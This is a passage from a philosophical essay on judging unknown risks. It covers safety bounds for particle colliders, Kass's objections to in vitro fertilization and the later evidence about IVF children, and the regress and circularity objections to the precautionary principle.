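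Even a sound bound on risk may be too high to accept. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplies the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ that Dar and colleagues gave for ten years of RHIC by six billion people, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. He stresses that a bound is not an estimate and that the true risk may well be zero. But he asks whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk equalled the bound, and he is sure that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The head of the CERN panel called the multiplication "absurd". The calculation seems reasonable to me, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a forecast.

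Jaffe and colleagues at first said that some bounds weaker than this left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent suggests that people should agree on an acceptable bound well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should take part. He draws a comparison with British guidance on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million a year. He calculates that applying this standard consistently to the death of everyone on Earth would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

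### When the bounding argument is itself mistaken

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a problem that applies to every small number of this sort. If a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. To get the chance of disaster overall, we also have to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

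P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the bound is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster if it does is 1 in 10,000. The first product is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about 101 in a billion, roughly a hundred times the bound. Ord and colleagues' example uses a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster given a mistake, which brings the total to about one in a million.

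Almost all of this total comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the physicists improved their bound from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about 1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident of having made no arithmetical mistakes.

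Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that 1 in 1,000 is a modest guess. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the overall chance about 0.3%.

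Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived, however often other planets are destroyed. They tried to solve this problem using the Earth's date of formation. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours, so catastrophes must be rare. From this they calculated that the risk of an accelerator causing a catastrophe is at most one in a trillion a year.

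Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair was also faulty. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate once they exist, a planet that formed late is as likely as an early one to last long enough for observers to evolve, so Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning would work for a catastrophe that ruined a region of space even before its planets had formed, as the collapse of empty space might, but not for a strangelet or an asteroid. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published the gap in its safety case, and their correction was open to a serious objection.

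I find Ord and colleagues convincing on the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake, but less so on the chance of disaster if it does. They admit that hardly anyone knows what figure to use for the second, but think it would be bold to put it below 0.15% for the LHC without a substantive argument. But finding a mistake in a proof that a machine is safe is not much evidence that the machine is dangerous, because most mistakes in a long calculation have nothing to do with whether strangelets exist. Jaffe and colleagues make a similar point about the loopholes in the cosmic-ray bounds, which would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely even if they were real. Someone who thought the chance of disaster given a mistake was one in a billion would hardly need to revise the original bound.

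The LHC's safe operation since 2009 doesn't settle how dangerous it was, because it would very probably have run without incident even if the chance of a disaster had been 1 in 1,000.

Bounds can still be useful under the formula. Physicists can add independent arguments, so that a disaster requires several of them to fail together. The LHC's safety case on black holes does this. Theory predicts that small black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge and so would have been caught inside the Earth. If they were also neutral, old dense stars would have disappeared. Kent warns that such arguments may share assumptions, so one error could undermine several of them.

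Ord and colleagues also deny that their argument makes everything too dangerous, even dropping a pencil. Nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Their formula therefore counts against an experiment only if somebody has some idea of how the disaster would happen.

### What asking for a bound concedes

Suppose a committee asks whether anyone can bound an experiment's long-term effects, and no one can. If this makes no difference to the committee's decision, the bounding view amounts to weighing the known side-effects and ignoring the rest. If it counts against the experiment, then not knowing how bad the effects could be is an objection, and the precautionary side is right on that point.

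I think defenders of the bounding view should accept this, though they would still disagree with their opponents about when the objection has been met. On the bounding view, a low enough upper limit on the chance of serious harm fully answers the objection, even if nobody knows what harms remain possible. If 10,000 people have taken a drug for ten years without serious harm, a reviewer has no good reason to keep objecting that it might cause some unknown serious harm within ten years, unless she considers a 0.03% chance too high. Someone who thinks that any exposure to unknown hazards wrongs people might still object.

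They could avoid the concession by asking for a bound only when there is a specific reason to suspect a late harm, so that ignorance alone would not count. The European Medicines Agency follows a rule like this only for harms that appear after the first year, since it expects about 100 patients to take a drug for a year even when nothing specific points to late effects. The rule doesn't fit the colliders, because physicists had no evidence that strangelets exist and still thought it right to calculate a limit. A speculative mechanism that did not obviously contradict known physics was enough. If regulators applied the same standard to drugs, any pharmacologist who could think of a speculative mechanism for late harm could delay a trial for ten years.

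The best explanation of the difference is probably the size of the loss and whether anybody could stop it. A company can withdraw a drug that turns out to injure one patient in 500, protecting everyone not already injured, but nobody could withdraw a strangelet. If this is right, how much ignorance a committee should tolerate depends on the worst outcome that somebody can give a reason to fear.

The bounding view is hardest to apply to harms that could last a lifetime when no natural record can substitute for the missing follow-up. The doctors who first proposed in vitro fertilization could not bound its effects at age forty, because no one had yet been born through it. Staged testing can lower the upper bound on early harms, but it does much less to bound harms that take forty years to appear. If a missing bound is a decisive objection, the bounding view would have ruled out the first IVF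 birth. If it is a pro tanto reason, which other reasons can outweigh, a committee has to weigh it against the experiment's possible benefits. But the bounding view starts from the claim that a harm without evidence cannot be weighed.

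## Unknown hazards as a reason to abstain: the argument over in vitro fertilization

In 1971, seven years before the first birth by in vitro fertilization (IVF), the American doctor Leon Kass argued in *Babies by Means of in Vitro Fertilization* that nobody should attempt one, because nobody could say what it would do to the child. In IVF, doctors take eggs from a woman's ovary, fertilise them in a dish and place an embryo in her womb. By then, the British researchers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe had grown a few human embryos to the stage at which an embryo normally implants, a ball of about a hundred cells, but nobody had reported a pregnancy. Kass set aside the ethics of work in the dish and objected to placing an embryo in the womb, because that might produce a child.

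### Kass's case for abstaining

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows how likely IVF is to injure the child.
2. Animal experiments and tests on embryos cannot settle the question.
3. The child cannot consent to the hazard.
4. IVF is not a treatment for the child.
5. Doctors should not expose people to an unknown hazard that they have not accepted and that does nothing to treat them.

If all five are true, doctors should not attempt IVF.

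Kass argued that the risks were unknown because researchers had done little to look for them. In one mouse experiment, nearly half of the transferred embryos became apparently normal young, although only 4% of the original eggs got that far. Researchers had seen no gross deformities in mice or rabbits, but they had not searched systematically for milder defects or for ones that appear later in life. Nobody had managed IVF in a monkey. Kass thought doctors should at least be producing normal monkeys regularly before they tried the procedure on people.

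Even if monkeys conceived in vitro were normal, the risk to humans would remain uncertain. Something in the culture fluid might damage a human embryo but not a monkey embryo, and monkey experiments could not show whether a child would have an intellectual disability. Inspecting the human embryo would not remove this uncertainty. A microscope could show only roughly whether an embryo was normal, and most genetic tests of the time would have damaged it. The transfer itself could do harm after the last inspection. Kass even thought that the procedure might allow some abnormal embryos to implant that would have miscarried in an ordinary pregnancy.

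Kass expected critics to reply that scruples about unknown hazards would have stopped all of medicine. He answered that patients may accept dangerous new treatments for themselves, and parents may accept them for a sick child, because the person who bears the hazard also stands to gain. In IVF, the child bears the hazard for the parents' benefit. Kass denied that IVF treats even the mother, whose fallopian tubes remain blocked. It satisfies her desire for a child, which he called "perfectly normal and unobjectionable".

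Edwards replied that insulin, false teeth and spectacles also leave the underlying condition unchanged. His reply appears in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a volume of expert papers for the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US government on whether to fund IVF research. The reply is a good answer to the complaint that IVF isn't medicine, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who bears the hazard, because diabetics take the risks of insulin themselves.

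Kass called abstention a "presumption", which makes it sound like a pro tanto reason. But he thought it could be overridden only by an ethic on which parents have a pre-eminent right or duty to have their own biological child by whatever means, and he did not hold that ethic. For practical purposes, his objection was decisive. He also objected to imposing a risk in the strict sense, where the probability is known. In a footnote he applied a similar argument to couples who both carry the gene for the same severe recessive disease, whose children each have a one in four chance of the disease, and said that they should adopt.

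The difficulty comes with his practical proposal. He asked doctors to stop all attempts at least until somebody could assess the procedure and assure its safety. This sounds temporary, but he had just said that only humans could provide a full test, so nobody could meet the condition without doing what it forbade. (The charge of circularity against objections from ignorance starts from cases like this one.)

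One way to remove the tension is to read the moratorium as a permanent ban. The article's abstract supports this reading: "there appears to be no ethical way to proceed". The other way is to take "safety" to mean as much safety as tests on monkeys can show, which would explain why Kass also called for careful studies of young primates. But then he would have had to allow the first human transfers while some of the hazard was still unknown, which his fifth premise rules out.

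A moratorium might still have been useful for another reason. When teams are racing, the least cautious one is likely to go first, whatever the others think of the evidence. Kass suspected that researchers were racing to achieve the first transfer. He quoted a 1970 news report in which a 34-year-old woman hoped for an implant within six weeks, though the implant never took place.

### Ramsey's stricter version

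Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, held that nobody should "manipulate a patient into being" until they had ruled out every possibility of damage from the procedure. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who surveyed the debate for the Ethics Advisory Board, thought Ramsey objected less to the size of the risk than to deliberately creating someone who is certain to be a research subject and cannot have consented. If so, neither better animal evidence nor a limit on the possible harm would answer the objection.

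Edwards thought that requiring an unborn child's consent would abolish prenatal medicine, since a doctor could not offer a pregnant woman a sleeping pill or a caesarean for fear of disturbing the fetus. The ethicist Joseph Fletcher pointed out that children conceived in the ordinary way don't consent to their conception either. These replies show that lack of consent is not enough to condemn an act that affects an unborn child. They are weaker against the demand to rule out damage, because a caesarean usually protects the child or its mother from some other danger, whereas an embryo that doctors have not yet created is in no danger.

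### Walters's four arguments

Walters sorted what people had said about the risk to the child into four syllogisms. Three of them share the premise that nobody should begin research on patients until laboratory work has provided an adequate basis for estimating the likely risks. Edwards thought the laboratory work was already good enough for doctors to proceed, while Kass, the bioethicist Marc Lappé and the fertility researchers Luigi Mastroianni and Benjamin Brackett thought it wasn't and that doctors should wait. They disagreed about the evidence, and better studies could have settled the disagreement.

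There was little evidence from animals. Brackett counted fewer than 200 rabbits, about as many mice and fewer than 50 rats that had been born after IVF. Hardly anybody had studied primates, or animals such as cows that usually have one calf at a time. Edwards answered that early embryos had proved highly resistant to malformation in the species tested. A plausible reason is that cells at that stage can still replace one another, so a damaged embryo tends either to die or to recover. Edwards added that nobody had insisted on primate studies before kidney transplants or the contraceptive pill, and that many infertile couples would lose their chance of a child while they waited for such studies.

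Officials also wavered on what animal research to require. The government's draft rules of November 1973 called for enough animal testing, including on primates, to show that the technique was safe, and recommended studying the offspring of the IVF animals. The August 1974 revision mentioned only "animal studies".

Animal studies of this size could rule out a disaster but not a modest increase in harm. If none of 200 rabbits had a certain deformity, researchers could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its frequency in rabbits was below 1.5%. About 3% of ordinary human births involve a major birth defect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 5,300 births after IVF and as many without it, which was more monkeys than anyone was going to breed.

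Walters found a more drastic argument in some passages of Kass and Ramsey and in a report by the National Research Council:

- Nobody should begin research on patients until laboratory work has provided an adequate basis for estimating the likely risks.
- Laboratory work can never provide a basis for estimating some very important risks, such as the risk of intellectual disability.
- Therefore nobody should ever begin research on IVF in patients.

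According to this argument, the risks are unknown and unknowable. Walters noted that this would make further laboratory work irrelevant and the verdict irreversible. Kass's call for monkey studies therefore depended on the argument for waiting, and he weakened his case for those studies whenever he suggested that the risks were unknowable.

The argument depends on the words "never" and "adequate". "Never" is doubtful, because animals can provide some evidence about the brain. The Ethics Advisory Board's volume includes a paper by Gene Sackett on using nonhuman primates to study developmental risk after IVF. If monkeys conceived by IVF had been slow to learn, that would have been a reason to fear for human children, so normal learning in such monkeys should be some reassurance. "Adequate" is a bigger problem for the argument. If a basis is adequate only when it covers every important risk,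 the shared premise forbids the first use of any drug in pregnancy and of any anaesthetic in babies, since no animal can show a small effect on a child's reading. If a rough limit on the overall harm is enough, the evidence can be adequate despite a gap about one kind of harm, and the conclusion does not follow.

The remaining syllogism relies on what people know, or think they know, rather than on their ignorance. Ramsey, echoed by Kass, argued that the early stages of IVF research would certainly produce some deformed or disabled children, and that producing them is an immoral way to relieve infertility. The argument also needs the claim that IVF would cause the disabilities, because any few thousand births will include some disabled children, however they were conceived.

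### No harm, or no more than nature does

Kass and Ramsey both appealed to the maxim "do no harm". The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz considered several meanings of it. If it forbids intending harm, supporters of IVF already obey it. If it forbids doing more harm than good, only incompetent doctors break it. If it forbids risking harm, it would rule out most of medicine. He added that research always involves some ignorance and therefore some risk, so a rule that demands assured safety forbids all research.

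Gorovitz was right about assurance but somewhat unfair to Kass, whose 1971 article includes a milder standard that is easy to miss. Kass wrote that doctors need to know there will be no grave defects, "or at least no more than there are without the procedure".

Lappé, Fletcher and the Catholic theologian Charles Curran defended something like this standard, on which IVF is acceptable if its risks to the child are no greater than those of natural reproduction. Curran denied that anybody has an absolute right to a child, but thought a married couple's desire for one could justify exposing the child to some risk, as ordinary conception does. He did not accept aborting deformed fetuses, which was part of Edwards's plan, as a way to meet the standard. Ramsey also thought this sort of screening increased the risk to the fetus. Their complaint has some merit, because screening lowers the number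 of disabled children without making any of them healthier.

By 1979 Kass no longer asked doctors to exclude all risk of harm. In his paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, he said it would be enough if the risks were equivalent to those of normal procreation. He argued that a stricter rule would treat infertile couples unequally, since known carriers of genetic disease were allowed to reproduce. This argument reversed the emphasis of his 1971 footnote. He also suggested that parents who badly wanted a child might give it enough extra affection to offset a slightly higher, unknown risk of intellectual disability.

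Kass did not count the good health of the first IVF baby, born the year before, among these reasons. He thought that his earlier worry had drawn attention to the wrong issue, and that the distinctive dangers of IVF lay in what it might do to family ties and to how people think about procreation. He still opposed federal funding, and still agreed with Mastroianni and Brackett that nobody had assessed the physical risks well enough. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether his opposition had softened through better understanding or "greater callousness".

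In *The Long-Term Safety of Medically Assisted Reproduction*, Frith, Mertes and Williams argue that the natural baseline is arbitrary, because the rate at which ordinary conception goes wrong does not determine how much risk is acceptable. They report a rival standard, on which doctors may help if the child is likely to have at least a normal opportunity for a good life. They reject the demand for optimal conditions as impossible to meet, since every fertility treatment carries some risk and parents who conceive without help never meet it either.

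The argument for the baseline is consistency. A person who thinks a fertile couple may accept a 3% chance of a serious defect needs a reason to forbid an infertile couple from taking the same chance. One possible reason is that a doctor takes part in IVF and shares responsibility for the result. This gives a clinic a reason to refuse some requests, even when the state could not forbid a fertile couple from taking the same risk. But it doesn't show that a 3% risk becomes unacceptable when a doctor helps.

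It is also unclear which natural births IVF should be compared with. Women who need IVF are on average older than other mothers, and Walters listed several kinds of ordinary pregnancy with higher than average risks, such as those of women over 40 and of couples living in abject poverty. If the comparison is with births to healthy 25-year-olds, IVF might fail the test for reasons unrelated to fertilization in a dish.

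The baseline of natural conception is easier to meet than a guarantee of safety, but no easier for a committee to check beforehand. *Multiplex parenting* describes the same problem for in vitro gametogenesis, a proposed way of making eggs and sperm from other cells in the laboratory. To learn whether it is as safe as natural conception, researchers would need results from a large number of human pregnancies, which they are not allowed to start until they know. The paper suggests extensive animal research as a way out. Unless an effect is large, though, animal studies can only show that a technique probably meets the baseline. Anyone who defends the baseline therefore has to accept some ignorance on the child's behalf.

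### Can IVF harm a child who would not otherwise exist?

Walters noticed a problem behind all these arguments, though he said he could only identify it. The children at risk from IVF do not exist when doctors decide whether to go ahead. If the doctors refuse, those children never exist, so nobody is spared harm. If the doctors go ahead and IVF causes a child's disability, it is hard to say that the child is worse off, because without IVF the child would not exist.

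Philosophers now call this the non-identity problem, after Derek Parfit's discussion of it in 1984. The argument is that harming somebody means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Without IVF this child would never have existed, so IVF has harmed the child only if its life is so bad that it would have been better never to live. Frith and colleagues point out that even most people with severe disabilities think their lives are worth living. On this view, then, very few children could complain that IVF had harmed them.

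Kass's analogies don't solve the problem. To show that somebody can be injured before birth, he compared IVF with giving thalidomide to a pregnant woman. Thalidomide is a sedative that deformed thousands of children whose mothers took it in early pregnancy around 1960. Those children would have existed and been healthier without the drug, but an IVF child would not have existed without IVF. Kass's other example, insemination with deliberately irradiated sperm, is closer to IVF, but those parents could have used sperm that had not been irradiated. He also mentioned lawsuits in which children sued for "wrongful life", but no court had yet awarded damages in such a case.

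The non-identity argument defends the decision to use IVF much better than it defends careless IVF. Suppose a clinic has two culture fluids, and the cheaper one sometimes causes deafness. If a child is born deaf after the clinic uses the cheaper fluid, the same embryo would very probably have become a hearing child in the other fluid. That child has an ordinary complaint of having been harmed. Gorovitz similarly said that a doctor who negligently damages an embryo has injured somebody if the embryo later becomes a malformed person. So someone who accepts the non-identity argument can still insist on testing the fluids in animals and on stopping if a fluid looks harmful.

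On one view, risky conception is wrong only when the child's life would be worse than no life. *The path toward ectogenesis*, a paper about growing fetuses outside the womb, calls this a very low standard and reports that philosophers and bioethicists have not reached a consensus on it. Some philosophers hold instead that more suffering makes the world worse, whoever suffers.

This impersonal reason is stronger when the parents could have a healthier child by waiting. If monkey studies would take three years and lead to a safer method, a 28-year-old woman who waited for it would probably have a different child, with a better chance of good health. A 41-year-old who waited would probably have no child, so the reason to wait is much weaker. Kass's argument applies equally to both women, because the hazard to the child is equally unknown.

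### What happened to the children

Louise Brown was born in England on 25 July 1978, apparently healthy. According to one count in the Ethics Advisory Board's volume, Edwards and Steptoe had by then transferred about 200 embryos without success. Doctors did not wait for a rhesus monkey to be born through IVF, which first happened in 1983. Later methods often followed the same pattern. *Balancing animal welfare and assisted reproduction* lists egg freezing and the injection of a single sperm into an egg among the techniques that clinics adopted without much preclinical research.

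More than ten million people have been born through IVF and related techniques. Most are healthy, but on average these children have somewhat more medical problems than other children. Much of the difference came from twins and triplets, who are far more likely to be born early. Clinics used to transfer several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy, and they have reduced this harm by transferring only one.

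Birth defects are also somewhat more common after assisted conception. *Reproductive Technologies and the Risk of Birth Defects* (Davies, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reported them in 8.3% of assisted conceptions and 5.8% of other births in South Australia. Allowing for differences between the mothers, such as age, the odds were 28% higher. The adjusted increase was only 7% for standard IVF, which could easily have been chance, but 57% for sperm injection. Women with a history of infertility who conceived without help were also more likely to have an affected baby, so the parents' own biology probably explains part of the excess. *Congenital heart defects in children born after assisted reproductive technology* (Sargisian and colleagues, 2024) reported major heart defects in about 1.8% of such children in the Nordic countries and 1.2% of others.

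Kass said that tests on monkeys could not rule out intellectual disability. *Autism and Mental Retardation Among Offspring Born After In Vitro Fertilization* (Sandin, Nygren and colleagues, 2013) covers more than 2.5 million Swedish births, about 31,000 of them after IVF. Each year, doctors diagnosed an intellectual disability in about 46 of every 100,000 IVF children and 40 of every 100,000 others. Among children who were not twins or other multiples, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

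These results are much better than Kass feared, but they don't clearly meet his opponents' standard that the risks to the child be no greater than in natural reproduction. An increase of a quarter or a third in the odds of a birth defect fails that standard unless the parents' infertility accounts for all of it. Still, hardly anybody concludes that clinics should close. Most people seem willing to accept a small additional risk to have a child, which is a more permissive standard than Curran's or Kass's later one.

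The oldest person conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, is 48, so nobody yet knows how people conceived this way fare in their seventies. Frith and colleagues explain that this evidence comes slowly because researchers cannot ask a future child to commit to decades of check-ups when treatment starts, and because such long studies are hard to fund. They support a third label, "innovative", between "experimental" and "established", for treatments that have passed their first trials but lack long-term evidence. Techniques also change before that evidence arrives, so the health of someone conceived in 1978 is only indirect evidence about the health of someone conceived from an embryo frozen for a year with modern methods.

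### Does a good outcome answer the objection?

Kass argued that nobody knew whether children conceived through IVF would be deformed, which was true in 1971, and that doctors may not gamble with a child's health without knowing. Defenders of new reproductive techniques often cite IVF as a case in which the cautious side was wrong, but Kass did not predict deformities, and a good result doesn't show that the decision was justified on the evidence available at the time. A pharmacist who hands over a drug without checking the patient's allergies, for example, has done something wrong even if the patient recovers.

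Edwards had argued that little harm was likely because early embryos resist malformation, and the later births are what one would expect if he was right. This suggests that people knew more about the risks in 1971 than Kass supposed, and that Kass gave too little weight to indirect evidence. The births do not help in a case where nobody has a comparable reason to expect little harm.

One success is also a poor guide to how often unknown hazards turn out to be serious. People remember IVF because it is still in use. A historical test of Kass's rule would also have to include thalidomide, which pregnant women took when there was little evidence of its effects on a fetus, and techniques that clinics tried and quietly dropped.

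The good outcome does show what would have been lost if doctors had refused to try IVF. The clearest losers would have been the people who wanted children and could not have them. It is harder to say that the children would have lost anything, since they would never have existed. Anyone who uses the non-identity problem to deny that IVF could harm these children should be careful about counting their ten million lives in favor of IVF as though the children would otherwise have been deprived.

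There is another reason the first births could not have reassured Kass. By the formula behind the rule of three, one healthy baby is consistent with a 95% chance of serious harm to the next. Even a few hundred healthy babies would have set an upper limit only on the rate of harms that doctors can see at birth. If the first few babies had been badly injured, Edwards and Steptoe would presumably have stopped, and a handful of children would have been harmed instead of thousands. This is an important safeguard for somebody who weighs harms, but on Kass's principle it makes no difference to the first child, who faces the whole unknown hazard without having agreed to it.

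## The charge of circularity

Kass asked doctors to wait for an assurance of safety that only human births could have given. In *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (2002), the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm turned a problem of this kind into a general argument against caution. They were replying to the philosopher Walter Glannon, who had urged caution about slowing human ageing.

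Natural selection removes harmful mutations more effectively if they strike before people have children than if they strike in old age. In *Extending the human life span* (2002), Glannon thought that altering the genetics of ageing might, over many generations, shift most harmful mutations to earlier in life, so that people in the distant future fell ill and died sooner. He saw this as a reason to "carefully consider" the consequences before using such treatments widely. Harris and Holm took him to be asking for a very long pause, and thought his argument depended on the precautionary principle, although he did not mention it.

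Glannon could name the harm and describe how it might come about, so he was objecting from uncertainty, not ignorance. His worry is unusually hard to test. A trial of a life-extending drug could show whether it gave its users cancer, but not what would happen to their descendants twenty generations later. Fruit flies can produce twenty generations within a year, so they could provide some evidence, if results in flies apply to humans.

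### Three charges against caution

Harris and Holm attacked roughly the following rule: if an activity threatens serious harm that nobody could reverse or remedy, people must prevent any possibility of that harm, for example by banning the activity, even if the harm is unlikely. They brought three charges against the rule, which are easy to confuse.

One charge is that the rule leads to a regress. The critics' example is genetically modified plants. Uncertainty about these plants was greatest before anybody had made one, when theoretical models suggested possible harms and nobody had data to test them. Under the rule, researchers would have had to stop there, and would never have collected the data. Likewise, before farmers grow a modified crop commercially, it seems sensible to run large field experiments to see whether its genes spread to other plants. But the rule forbids those experiments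 because the genes might spread. For the same reason, it forbids small experiments, and then growing the plants in a laboratory.

Some supporters of the principle want whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Harris and Holm replied that nobody can prove this. To prove that a crop will never cause a disaster, somebody would have to check every future planting, just as they would have to check every raven to prove that all ravens are black.

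Harris and Holm called their remaining charge "the paradox of precaution". One copy of the sickle cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause sickle cell disease. They took Glannon to oppose removing the gene because people would lose this protection. They objected that thousands of people would go on dying of sickle cell disease during the pause, so caution would itself cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly complained in an article for the Cato Institute that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

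Only the regress is a charge of circularity, because it depends on the idea that the forbidden experiment would supply the missing evidence. The complaint about proof does not depend on that idea, since even a thousand successful experiments would leave the next planting untested. The paradox of precaution would remain even if no evidence were missing. If everybody knew that a treatment would kill ten people a year and save a thousand, a rule against causing deaths would still forbid both using it and withholding it.

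The complaint about proof is correct, but it refutes only the demand for certainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the usual demand is that proponents show safety to some threshold. Proponents can meet that demand if a large enough group of volunteers is unharmed.

Harris and Holm also rejected a milder rule, on which people should give extra weight to any evidence that an activity is harmful. They argued that it would lead people to many false beliefs, because it favours one side whatever the quality of the evidence. This would be a good objection to a rule about what to believe, but people can apply the rule when deciding how to act without changing their beliefs. Somebody who takes a coat when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain doesn't have to believe that it will rain, and a regulator can restrict a chemical on weak evidence while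 still describing the evidence as weak.

The paradox of precaution is the most damaging of the three for anyone who wants to ban whatever might be disastrous. *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (Stich 1978) had already pointed out that early genetic engineering research might end in catastrophe, but that abandoning it might too, for example if the climate changed and nobody knew how to adapt crops quickly enough to prevent famine. A rule that counts harms on both sides can survive this objection. The philosopher Daniel Steel (not the Steel of the paper on challenge trials) requires that the rule recommending a precaution not also forbid it. A pause that is certain to result in thousands of deaths would probably fail his test.

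### When the regress starts and stops

Munthe's *Precautionary Principle* (2020) describes an early stage of "skepticism and scorn" in the debate about the principle, and Harris and Holm's paper fits that description. Replies soon followed, many of them about which version of the principle the critics had refuted. Supporters have proposed several versions, which differ in important ways.

| Version | How good the evidence must be | How bad the harm must be | What follows |
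|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Short of full scientific certainty | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Governments may not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Some causal links not yet established | Harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| David Resnik, 2003 | A plausible threat | Serious | Reasonable measures to prevent or reduce it |
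| Harris and Holm's target, 2002 | A weak causal link will do | Serious, irreversible and impossible to remedy | Measures that remove any possibility of harm |

The ethicist Jonathan Hughes argued in 2006 that Harris and Holm had combined the strongest parts of the Rio and Wingspread versions and left out Rio's condition that the measures be cost-effective. He proposed a general form for all such rules:

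If the evidence that an activity will cause harm is stronger than E, and the harm is more serious than S, take action A.

A rule becomes stricter as E or S falls, or as A becomes more drastic. In the regress, E is almost zero, because untested models are enough to stop the research, and A is always a ban. Harris and Holm put "credible" in brackets before "threats" in one statement of the rule, but ignored it when they argued that the rule would block anything with the slightest theoretical possibility of harm. They also set S very low when it suited them, suggesting that the inventor of apple pie should have stopped after the first one because people have choked on apple pie. Hughes replied that there is no evidence that apple pie increased the number of people who choke, and that people who eat it choose to do so.

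For example, suppose a company has genetically modified oilseed rape to resist insects, and critics fear that the new genes will spread to its wild relatives. The company plans to grow the crop in a sealed greenhouse, then in a small plot, then in a large field trial, and finally on farms. The genes could reach no wild plants from the greenhouse, 10 hectares of them from the plot, 10,000 hectares from the trial and millions from the farms. Suppose also that S is set at 100 hectares and E at the strongest evidence that models alone can provide, so that only an actual measurement of spreading genes exceeds it.

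The greenhouse and the plot fall below S, so they can go ahead whatever the models predict. The plot then shows whether the genes spread. If they do, the large trial exceeds both thresholds, and the company is not allowed to run it. This ban rests on evidence and is not a deadlock. If the genes don't spread, the trial can go ahead and provide evidence about the farms. The regress therefore stops at the first step where either the harm is below S or the evidence of harm is below E. It fails to stop only if even the smallest step exceeds both thresholds.

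Changing A can also help. Hughes pointed out that regulators could reduce the spread of pollen from a modified crop without banning it, by requiring a strip of empty land around it.

Sandin (2006) made a related reply in *A Paradox Out of Context*. He complained that Harris and Holm had taken the principle too literally, and that in practice people who apply it specify the threat, the action and the amount of prior evidence required. Holm answered in *Reply to Sandin* that important principles are supposed to be taken literally. He quoted a 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea, which requires governments to act whenever there is reason to assume that a substance may damage, among other things, amenities. This is a fair point, because at least one treaty does contain a very strict version of the principle.

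Holm also denied that specifying the threat and the evidence would have stopped the regress for modified plants. He argued that researchers had already identified important risks just before they made the first one, and that it was reasonable to take these risks seriously even though they rested on extrapolation and speculation. He may be right about the evidence, but a single plant in a sealed greenhouse could do very little damage to the environment, even if every model was correct. The regress would apply to the greenhouse only if the harm there also exceeded S, and Holm gave no reason to think it would.

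European law treats modified plants much as the oilseed rape example does. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) requires governments to follow the precautionary principle when they regulate the release of genetically modified organisms. Releases are also supposed to proceed "step by step", with researchers relaxing containment and increasing the scale only if the earlier steps suggest that the next is safe. Holm could reply that this is not really the precautionary principle, since he suspected that whatever officials apply under that name may be as far from it as British law on killing is from "Thou shalt not kill". But then his argument refutes a principle that European regulators don't use.

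### Ignorance needs a different formula

Hughes's formula does not fit the reviewer who says that nobody knows what the blood-pressure drug does after a year. She has no evidence that it does harm after a year, so however low the company sets E, short of zero, her objection has no effect. The formula avoids the regress partly by leaving ignorance out. Her objection needs a rule that works the other way round:

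Unless the evidence that any harm will stay below S is stronger than E, take action A.

Here E measures evidence of safety, and a lack of evidence is enough to trigger the rule. Stich discussed a principle of this sort, that nobody should continue an activity without "considerable assurance" that disaster is very unlikely. He thought the principle was "not lightly dismissed", though he found it odd that it ignores benefits. He contrasted it with a ban on everything that might conceivably lead to catastrophe. Such a ban would end almost all scientific research, since any new chemical might turn out to be a terrible carcinogen.

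The reversed rule produces a deadlock more easily than Hughes's, because nothing new has a record. It still allows a first step if other evidence, such as the size of the step, shows that the harm will stay below S. A sealed greenhouse limits the damage whatever is wrong with the modified oilseed rape. Limiting the number of people in a drug trial works less well, because most people would count the death of one volunteer as serious. If S is lower than one death, keeping the trial to forty people does not satisfy the rule, and the reviewer and the company then disagree about whether the evidence from animals and similar drugs exceeds E.

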